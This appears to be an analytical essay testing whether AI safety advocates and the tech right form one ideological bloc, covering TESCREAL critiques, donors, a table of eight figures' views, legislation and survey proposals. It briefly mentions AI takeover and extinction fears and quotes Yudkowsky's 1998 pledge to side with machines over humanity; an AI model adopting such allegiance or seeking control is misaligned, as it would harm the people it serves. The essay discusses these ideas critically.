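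The other link is intelligence research. First-wave eugenicists treated intelligence as a single, largely inherited quantity, and many used IQ tests to rank people by it. *Whose Safety?* (Ahmed et al., 2026) argues that the TESCREAL movements still rely on this conception. On that view, anyone who accepts such a scale for people can easily imagine a machine far above the top of it, and may value people according to their place on it.

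Torres has evidence that some leading figures do think this way. Bostrom once wrote to the Extropians' mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. After Torres found the email, Bostrom apologized for the slur but, Torres says, did not withdraw the claim. Bostrom also listed among existential risks the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children until humanity could no longer sustain an advanced society. Truthdig cites a former effective altruist who told Vox that leaders of the movement had tested a scorecard that deducted points from members with an IQ below 120.

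This evidence is damaging, and Bostrom is too central a figure to dismiss as an outlier. It also connects the descent version of the claim to the far right, because neoreactionaries make similar claims about race and intelligence, and some LessWrong readers sympathized with them.

Still, the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on any of it. A machine that planned, invented and persuaded much better than people could be dangerous even if IQ tests measured nothing and every human group were equally able. Eugenics also doesn't lead only to the far right. Huxley co-wrote a book in 1935 attacking Nazi racial theory, and Sweden's Social Democrats ran a sterilization program for decades.

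The fear of AI arose independently, decades before the Extropians organized, which counts against common descent. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure a machine's purpose was the one they really wanted. Gebru and Torres could fairly reply that these warnings had no movement or money behind them until the Extropians and their heirs supplied both.

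### Common premises

AI safety researchers and accelerationists both tend to believe that superhuman AI is coming soon and will decide humanity's future. Citation Needed says that effective altruism and e/acc both assume this. AI company leaders often express similar beliefs in their writing. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) examined 14 texts by members of the AI industry's elite and found that ten (71%) both predicted a future close to a utopia and treated technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress.

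The 71% figure is good evidence about how executives talk, but the optimism it measures is what many AI safety researchers reject.

People can also agree about what a technology will do and disagree completely about what to do with it. In 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Edward Teller both thought an atomic bomb was possible and drove together to see Albert Einstein about it. They came from the same city and belonged to the same small circle of refugees. Szilard later campaigned for arms control, and Teller for the hydrogen bomb.

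This version of the claim would fail if important members of the supposed bloc did not accept the premise, and Yarvin, the founder of neoreaction, rejects it. He thinks AI could never take over. Shared premises can link AI safety to Land and to e/acc, but not to him. The premise could also be correct, in which case people with no connection to Silicon Valley would come to believe it as the evidence grew.

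### Common patrons

Thiel, who backed both Yudkowsky's institute and Yarvin's company, is again the main example. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru recalls someone telling her more than ten years earlier that Thiel had given the keynote at an effective altruism conference and had told people there to work on AI. Torres adds that the Singularity Summit helped DeepMind get its first money from Thiel. Jaan Tallinn, who funds much AI safety work, was another early investor in DeepMind.

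These gifts and investments show that a few rich men took an early interest in AI, when hardly anyone else would fund it. The money would have created a bloc only if it also kept the recipients in line with the donor's politics, or at least with one another. This version of the claim would be weaker if the recipients ignored their donor's politics, or if he lost interest and they found support elsewhere. Thiel did lose interest, and the largest donor to AI safety since then, Dustin Moskovitz, has given tens of millions of dollars to help elect Democrats.

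### A common political program

Becker, Maréchal and Toscano make the most serious accusation, that the bloc wants to end democracy. Wallens (2026) argues in *Red Lines* that the industry's warnings of a rogue AI apocalypse hide reactionary aims.

The best support for Becker's version is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that the first superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Nobody would vote on its decisions, so Becker has some reason to say that the ideology ends with an AI in charge. But Yudkowsky wanted the AI to take everyone's wishes into account, whereas Yarvin wants one man to run the state like a company. Yudkowsky also no longer thinks anyone should try to build such an AI now.

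Becker's book describes more ordinary politics. According to *More Everything Forever: A New Book Critique of EA*, a summary on effective altruism's main forum, the book's chapter on the movement covers links to the RAND Corporation and a think tank in Washington, influence on the British politicians Dominic Cummings and Rishi Sunak, and Carrick Flynn's failed run for Congress in Oregon. Flynn ran as a Democrat. Critics can reasonably ask whether a small movement with rich donors should have so much influence, but it sought that influence within democratic institutions.

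Maréchal defines the AI cult by its belief that people have a moral duty to build superintelligence as quickly as possible, with whatever resources it takes. This fairly describes Verdon and Andreessen, but it excludes Yudkowsky, who wants governments to forbid building superintelligence.

A shared political program would be easier to observe than a shared origin. If AI safety and the far right had one, they would support the same laws and candidates, defend each other from common enemies, and want the same people in power. The claim that they share a program would be wrong if they repeatedly did the opposite when it hurt their own interests.

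### Common effects

The last version of the claim doesn't require the two sides to agree. Citation Needed argues that both the promise that AI will cure every disease and the threat that it will kill everyone distract people from present harms, such as biased algorithms, badly paid hidden labor and the loss of artists' rights. Both also make AI companies seem very important, which is good for business. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that such claims have a political effect. If a technology might save or destroy the world, leaving it to a few trusted experts seems sensible, and the companies are willing to provide those experts.

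Much of this is true. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had once worked for Goertzel, and Torres says that Yudkowsky's writing helped inspire Amodei to work on AI. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, partly by getting many of its builders interested in it. Ahmed et al. say that the threat of apocalypse has driven these people to develop AI first, rather than stopping them from developing it. That fairly describes how OpenAI and Anthropic began, since the founders of each worried about what less careful rivals would do.

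This version would be less plausible if the warnings cost the companies money, led to rules they opposed, or made the public more willing to restrain them. But even if the critics are right about the effects, that doesn't make AI safety and the far right one bloc, because opposing groups can benefit the same companies. The argument about effects does give AI safety researchers a reason to think harder about whom their warnings help, whether or not any of them ever had ties to the Extropians.

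### Does the acronym join people who disagree?

Brennan's main complaint is that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven beliefs as if they held all of them.

Torres replies that the seven communities are distinct and that nobody claimed otherwise. Torres asks readers to imagine a six-foot-wide map of ideologies on a wall. The seven occupy different places when viewed up close but merge when viewed from across the room, while Gebru and Torres's own views are more than five feet away from them on the map.

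The distances on such a map depend on what it measures. On a map of opinions about whether companies should be allowed to build superhuman AI now, Torres would be close to Yudkowsky and far from Verdon because, as Brennan points out, Torres supports a possibly permanent moratorium on AI research. Torres could answer that Yudkowsky wants a pause only until the AI is safe. Even so, this map is more useful than the first for anyone deciding which laws to pass this year.

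Torres's definition has also changed. In 2023 Torres defined a TESCREAList as anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies, which would include a LessWrong reader who donates mosquito nets. In the later essay, Torres counts only people who believe that humanity ought to create a posthuman species, and says this excludes some effective altruists. This definition is much better because it specifies a belief that someone can affirm or deny, but it leaves open how many people in AI safety it covers. Torres says that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, while a reader on LessWrong guessed that the figure was under 20% even among employees of technology companies, and neither cited a survey.

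### Is it guilt by association?

The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, which means judging an idea by its origin. Having a eugenicist great-great-grandfather, for example, does not make someone a eugenicist. The post also objects that two movements can share many members without deserving the same criticism.

The first of Torres's two replies is that the acronym is a term of intellectual history. Torres argues that nobody can fully explain why companies are racing to build superhuman AI without mentioning all seven ideologies and the people who spread them. This is a good answer in part, since historians have to trace who influenced whom. But a movement can help explain the race even if its members don't want the race to continue.

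The other reply is that transhumanism is eugenics now, whatever its origins, because it aims to improve the human stock. Defenders call it "liberal eugenics" and say people would choose enhancements for themselves. Torres thinks it would restrict freedom in practice. This is a serious argument about what transhumanists want, and it doesn't rely on Huxley. But "eugenics" is a damning word mainly because of forced sterilization and murder, so critics who apply it to voluntary enhancement still need to explain how coercion would arise.

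Torres concedes that the authors introduced the term for people they saw as "deeply problematic (racist, sexist, etc.)", which makes the charge of smearing harder to answer. Another LessWrong reader responded to this by complaining that the essay gave no sources for such serious accusations. Torres has given evidence elsewhere, including the Bostrom email, but it concerns particular people, and using the acronym extends the accusation to everyone it covers.

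### What about researchers from outside?

Many people who fear AI never belonged to any of the seven movements. Hinton and Bengio are the best-known examples, and the 2024 survey found the same fear widespread among academic AI researchers. Brennan adds that many people who work on AI have never heard of these ideologies.

Gebru and Torres answer that they are explaining the race to build AGI, not classifying everyone who works on it. Globaia says in its guide to their paper that many people in AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. Torres goes further and says that transhumanism is so common in Silicon Valley that people no longer notice it, just as nobody bothers to announce that they believe the Earth is round.

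This could be true of many engineers, since people do absorb ideas without knowing where they came from. But if researchers who accept the label and researchers who have never heard of it both count as evidence for the theory, then nothing a researcher says could count against it. Torres's later definition makes the theory testable, because an interviewer could ask people whether they want humanity to create posthuman successors.

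*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* places Hinton, with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, among the "cyberlibertarians" who warn about AI. But Hinton calls himself a socialist, and he moved to Canada in the 1980s partly because he did not want the American military to pay for his research.

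## Does the hostility refute that claim?

The hostility counts heavily against the idea that AI safety and the tech right share a political program. It hardly affects the idea that they share intellectual origins, because groups with common origins can become hostile to each other. The versions of the claim about premises, patrons and effects need separate tests. Most of the hostility also comes from people who are not neoreactionaries, so a quarrel between David Sacks and Anthropic is weak evidence about what AI safety researchers think of Curtis Yarvin. The researchers' own statements about Yarvin are better evidence.

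### Common descent

Hostility between the two sides does not refute the claim that they share an origin. Protestants and Catholics also share one, and they fought each other for generations. To refute the claim, someone would have to show that the two sides got their ideas from different places.

Some evidence, however, supports Émile Torres's family tree. The magazine Arc quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, as writing in 1998, when he was still a teenager, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity." He did not know whether the Singularity would improve human beings or take them apart for their atoms, and he said that if he had to choose, he would side with the machines. That view resembles Nick Land's and is very close to the one Yudkowsky now fights. It is stronger evidence for the family tree than most of what critics usually cite.

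But Yudkowsky changed his mind, and his later politics were the opposite of what his 1998 allegiance would have suggested. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* notes that a surprising number of his enemies credit him as an inspiration, so the same writings led people in opposite directions.

The claim of shared descent also applies to only some of AI safety's opponents. Peter Thiel helped start the Singularity Summit, and Marc Andreessen borrowed from Land, but Sacks and Donald Trump have no known link to the Extropians or their heirs.

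### Who on the tech right expects superintelligence?

If both sides expected superintelligence and disagreed only about what to do, they would share an important premise. Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes Silicon Valley roughly this way. It puts Andreessen and, with qualifications, Thiel in a school that expects AI to bring something like a utopia, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at the head of the school that expects doomsday.

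This makes the tech right look more united than it is. Thiel compared AI to the internet of the late 1990s, a much more modest expectation than utopia. The government's use of the term "super intelligence" is also weak evidence that it expects a machine smarter than all of humanity. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a White House website, says the country is in a race for super intelligence and intends to win. But the programs it advertises include AI lessons for schoolchildren, a student competition and faster permits for data centers, none of which requires anyone to expect such a machine.

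The table lists public statements by eight people, with the year of each. A blank means no clear statement is known.

| | Is superintelligence near? | Could it kill us? | Should the state restrain it? | Stated view of democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Gives no date (2025) | Yes, by default (2025) | Yes, with a worldwide ban (2025) | |
| Amodei | Perhaps by 2026 (2024) | Yes (2023) | Yes (2026) | In favor (2024) |
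| Musk | Within five years (2026) | Yes, a 10% to 20% chance (2024) | Yes (2024) | Trump had to win to preserve it (2024) |
| Andreessen | Expects an "intelligence takeoff" (2023) | No (2023) | No (2023) | Wants liberal democracies to be strong (2023) |
| Sacks | No sign of a sudden takeoff (2025) | Calls the fear a panic (2026) | No, safety is up to developers (2026) | |
| Thiel | Expects something like the 1990s internet (2025) | Takes the fear seriously (2025) | No (2025) | Incompatible with freedom (2009) |
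| Yarvin | Doubts it could ever matter much (about 2022) | No (about 2022) | | Prefers monarchy (2025) |
| Land | Expects it, without a date (2017) | Humanity is a "temporary host" (2017) | No (2013) | Against (2012) |

Yudkowsky's answers come from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares. Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2024 essay, he expressed hope that AI would help democracy and the rule of law spread. Maréchal quotes Elon Musk's forecast, made at the World Economic Forum in 2026, that AI would be "smarter than all of humanity collectively" within five years. Andreessen's answers come from his two 2023 essays. Sacks gave his 2026 answers in an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

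Thiel stated his view of democracy in a 2009 essay for the Cato Institute, and he may have softened it since. Land set out his in a 2012 essay. According to Kritik Bakis, Land sees modern politics as a constant transfer of resources from productive people to unproductive ones.

Yudkowsky, Amodei and Musk all think AI could kill everyone and want governments to restrain it. Andreessen and Sacks reject both ideas. Thiel, Yarvin and Land have all doubted or turned against democracy, but they disagree about AI. Land expects a superintelligence and welcomes it, Yarvin thinks one could never take over, and Thiel expects AI to be useful but limited.

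If belief in superintelligence and hostility to democracy belonged to one ideology, the same people should tend to hold both. Of the eight people compared, only Land clearly does. This is a rough check, because eight famous people are not a representative sample and the most important column is blank for two of them. People's stated views can also be a poor guide to how much they value democracy. Musk, for example, said he was defending it and then backed far-right parties in Europe.

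The premise has also spread far beyond Silicon Valley. Henry Farrell, reviewing Adam Becker's book in Lawfare, says the Biden administration bet the country's security on human-level AI arriving soon. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of China's Communist Party, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatened human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cautions that some readers may take this as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. A few days later Trump met Xi Jinping and said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. He said of superintelligence, "It may be too super." Two months earlier, he had called fears of an AI catastrophe a hoax.

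If this premise defined the bloc, Biden's security advisers and a Communist journal would belong to it, and the founder of neoreaction would not.

### Money that crosses the line

Hostility between the two camps is weak evidence that they have different funders, because investors will put money into companies whose opinions they dislike. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz was among the first backers of Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded to build safe superintelligence. In September 2025 Thiel gave lectures on the Antichrist in which he cast people in the AI safety movement as its helpers. In February 2026 his Founders Fund helped lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic. The Pentagon banned Anthropic two weeks after the investment.

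Thiel's firm invested in Anthropic even though he warns against the people there, probably because it expected the company to become more valuable. An investment is therefore much weaker evidence of sympathy than a gift, which brings no return. Thiel's early gifts to Yudkowsky's institute do show sympathy, so the case that the two sides shared patrons is good for the decade before 2015 and weak afterward. By 2026, rival donors were paying for opposing election campaigns over AI.

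### Do they want the same laws?

The quarrels between AI safety groups and the tech right are most relevant to the claim of a common program. The two took opposite sides on SB 1047, the proposed ban on state AI laws and Alex Bores's run for Congress, and each spent heavily to beat the other.

The exchanges of 2026 are further evidence. In June, Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (Transformer, *The best AI bill yet may not get far*). In September, Amodei called for a slowdown and international guardrails (TechSpot, *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*, 2026). Sacks asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). The president added in a post that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them (The New Daily,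 *Trump*, 2026).

Sacks had a point, since a company that thinks its next model might kill everyone is free not to train it. But a company that stops alone leaves the work to its rivals, which is why Amodei had asked for relief from antitrust law. The administration could easily have granted this if the two sides had wanted the same thing.

They also clashed over foreign aid, which has nothing to do with AI. Maréchal cites Musk's part in destroying American public health programs abroad as a sign of what believers in the "AI cult" are like. But her cult would include effective altruists, who have spent years raising money for that kind of work. GiveWell, the charity evaluator many of them rely on, made emergency grants in 2025 to keep some of the programs going. It would be strange for two parts of one bloc to work against each other like this.

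The evidence that AI safety has an anti-democratic program of its own is also thin. According to Brennan, the activities Torres holds against the movement include raising funds, taking part in governments and advising people on how to talk to journalists. Brennan answers that every social movement does these things.

### Do the warnings distract from other harms?

The two groups' hostility cannot refute the claim about common effects, because groups can sincerely attack each other and still benefit the same companies. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds data centers and AI weapons to the harms that talk of apocalypse supposedly distracts people from.

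Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction have this effect. Their three experiments, published in 2025, involved about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about present harms or about benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about bias or misinformation. Every group was more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

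Reading a few headlines differs from living through months of news, and journalists or legislators might be easier to distract than the public. But the 2026 elections fit the experiments. Two months after Jacob Coxon's warning dominated the news, voters voted against the industry on nearly every local ballot measure on data centers.

It is much better established that Yudkowsky's warnings helped draw people into building the technology he feared. His intentions and the tech right's dislike of him don't change that.

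### Is this a family quarrel?

People who defend the one-bloc claim have a good argument that the hostility is a sign of how much the rivals share. Stalin had Trotsky murdered, yet both were Bolsheviks, and they fought so bitterly because each wanted to lead the same revolution. On this view, Anthropic, OpenAI, Musk and the investors around Trump all want private American companies to build superhuman AI, and they are fighting over who will control it and on what terms.

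The investments in Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence fit this reply well, and so do some views on China. In his 2024 essay, Amodei argued that a coalition of democracies should build powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States had to beat China to superintelligence. He then started an investment fund based on his forecasts. Andreessen could agree with much of this. But Aschenbrenner wanted the lead partly so that the country could slow down without falling behind at the most dangerous moment, which Andreessen doesn't expect to come.

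Some rationalists and their friends have also been friendlier to the right than the hostility suggests. The rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan was pretty good. Geoffrey Miller spoke about his fear of extinction from AI at a conference of nationalists. In 2024 the forecasting conference Manifest met at a Berkeley venue run by the nonprofit behind LessWrong. Its speakers included several people known for their claims about race and genetics, as well as Richard Hanania, who had once written for white nationalist websites under a pseudonym and later disowned that writing. Some attendees objected publicly.

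Manifest is the most uncomfortable of these cases because the organizers chose whom to invite. Their invitations are evidence that part of the rationalist community tolerates people most institutions would turn away, but not that it agrees with them about AI, which few of those speakers were there to discuss. Praise for the Action Plan shows even less, since the plan recommended research that AI safety groups had wanted for years.

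The reply fails for people who want the project stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to close superintelligence companies and are not competing to run one. Torres would answer that Yudkowsky only wants a delay, but that delay could last decades and would ruin every company in the supposed family.

Factions of one movement also tend to unite against outsiders. But when Steve Bannon and many Democrats attacked the proposed ban on state AI laws, AI safety groups joined them against the investors. The comparison to the Bolsheviks doesn't fit either, because Trotsky never campaigned to outlaw communism.

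The term "family quarrel" fits the AI companies and their investors quite well, but it's a poor description of the people who want a halt. The companies and investors are linked by a shared industry. Car makers also fight over regulation, hire one another's engineers and have shareholders in common, and we don't need a secret ideology to explain that.

### What rationalists think of Yarvin and Trump

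In his May 2025 post *Moldbug Sold Out*, Scott Alexander accused Yarvin of betraying his own theory to support Trump, a president he should have feared. If rationalists and neoreactionaries were allies, Trump's return to power that year should have pleased both.

Alexander's case rests on what Yarvin wrote as Mencius Moldbug in the late 2000s. Yarvin then thought a populist strongman would probably be a disaster and worse than ordinary democracy. He proposed three safeguards. The ruler would be unelected, so he would owe nothing to supporters. A board of directors could dismiss him and use cryptographic keys to disable the weapons of troops who stayed loyal to him. His country would be one of many small states, with people and money free to move between them.

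Alexander listed sixteen conditions that the early Yarvin had treated as essential and found that the Trump administration met none of them. He also attacked Yarvin's newer argument that companies such as Apple are monarchies, and that almost any big company's chief executive would govern better than Washington. A company can manage with one boss because courts and police outside it enforce the rules. If Apple's chief executive kept the shareholders' money, the government would step in. A president who commands the police has nobody above him to do that, which is why constitutions divide power.

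A defender of the one-bloc claim could fairly point out that Alexander concedes a lot. He found the early proposals "cool" and had hoped that neoreactionaries would keep the good parts and build something useful. His main complaint is that Yarvin abandoned his safeguards, not that Yarvin rejected democracy in the first place. Few liberal critics would have read Yarvin so generously. But the argument about courts and police applies to any ruler without checks, including the one Yarvin originally wanted.

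Yarvin, too, is a discontented ally of the administration. emptywheel's *Yarvin On Trump And His Henchmen* describes a series of his posts from 2025, including "Actually You Shouldn't Van People", about officers who seized noncitizens on the street. He also criticized Trump's tariffs, though mainly for how Trump carried them out.

Other rationalists have opposed the administration over AI itself. Mowshowitz had liked the administration's Action Plan, but when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, he warned that the threats would damage national security and might endanger the republic. He seems to have judged each policy separately, which is hard to explain if he belonged to a pro-Trump or anti-Trump bloc.

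### Is AI safety an arm of the left?

Sacks and his former White House colleague Sriram Krishnan claim nearly the opposite, that AI safety is an ally of the left. Sacks relies on his map of billionaires' grants, and he could also cite Dustin Moskovitz's donations to Democrats and Anthropic's hires from the Biden administration.

These links are real, and much of the history that Timnit Gebru and Torres tell is accurate. But AI safety cannot be both an arm of the left and a branch of the far right, and each account omits the links that don't fit it. Sacks leaves out Thiel's gifts, Musk's $10 million and the former Trump aide on Anthropic's board, while critics on the left say little about Moskovitz's donations.

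The two camps sometimes even agree about why AI companies warn of catastrophe. Alexander collected theories about this in October 2026. The theory that the warnings are a distraction comes mostly from the left, and the theory that they are a bid for regulatory capture comes from Sacks, but both treat the warnings as a business tactic.

Both maps rely on links, which are very easy to find in a small community. Suppose that 5,000 people work in or around AI in the San Francisco area and that each knows 150 of the others, chosen at random. If two people don't know each other, each of the first person's acquaintances has about a 3% chance of knowing the second. The chance that none of them does is 0.97^150, or about 1%, so about 99% of such pairs share at least one acquaintance. Real acquaintances cluster, so the true figure would be lower for people in different circles, but a chain of two links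 would still be weak evidence of an alliance.

Without a comparison, a map with many connections may show only that someone looked for them. Researchers could check whether people in AI safety have more ties to neoreactionaries than other programmers of the same age in the same city do, or more ties to Democratic officials than people who work on housing or energy policy do.

Asking people what they believe would be better still. A survey of AI safety researchers could cover whether they want posthuman successors to replace humanity, whether they would accept rule without elections, and how they vote. Putting the same questions to AI engineers who oppose regulation and to academics in other fields could show which beliefs go together. The 2014 LessWrong survey included a few such questions, but it covered only the site's readers, and the movement has grown and changed a great deal since.

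Survey answers are easier to fake than choices that require a sacrifice, and Congress may soon force AI safety advocates to make some of those choices. Transformer, a newsletter that covers AI safety closely, has already said that a bill named for Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan is the best one yet. If Sacks is right that AI safety serves the left, we would expect its advocates to turn against strong safety bills when Republicans write them. If the advocates are in the same political bloc as the tech right, they would back down when a bill threatens the investors' companies.
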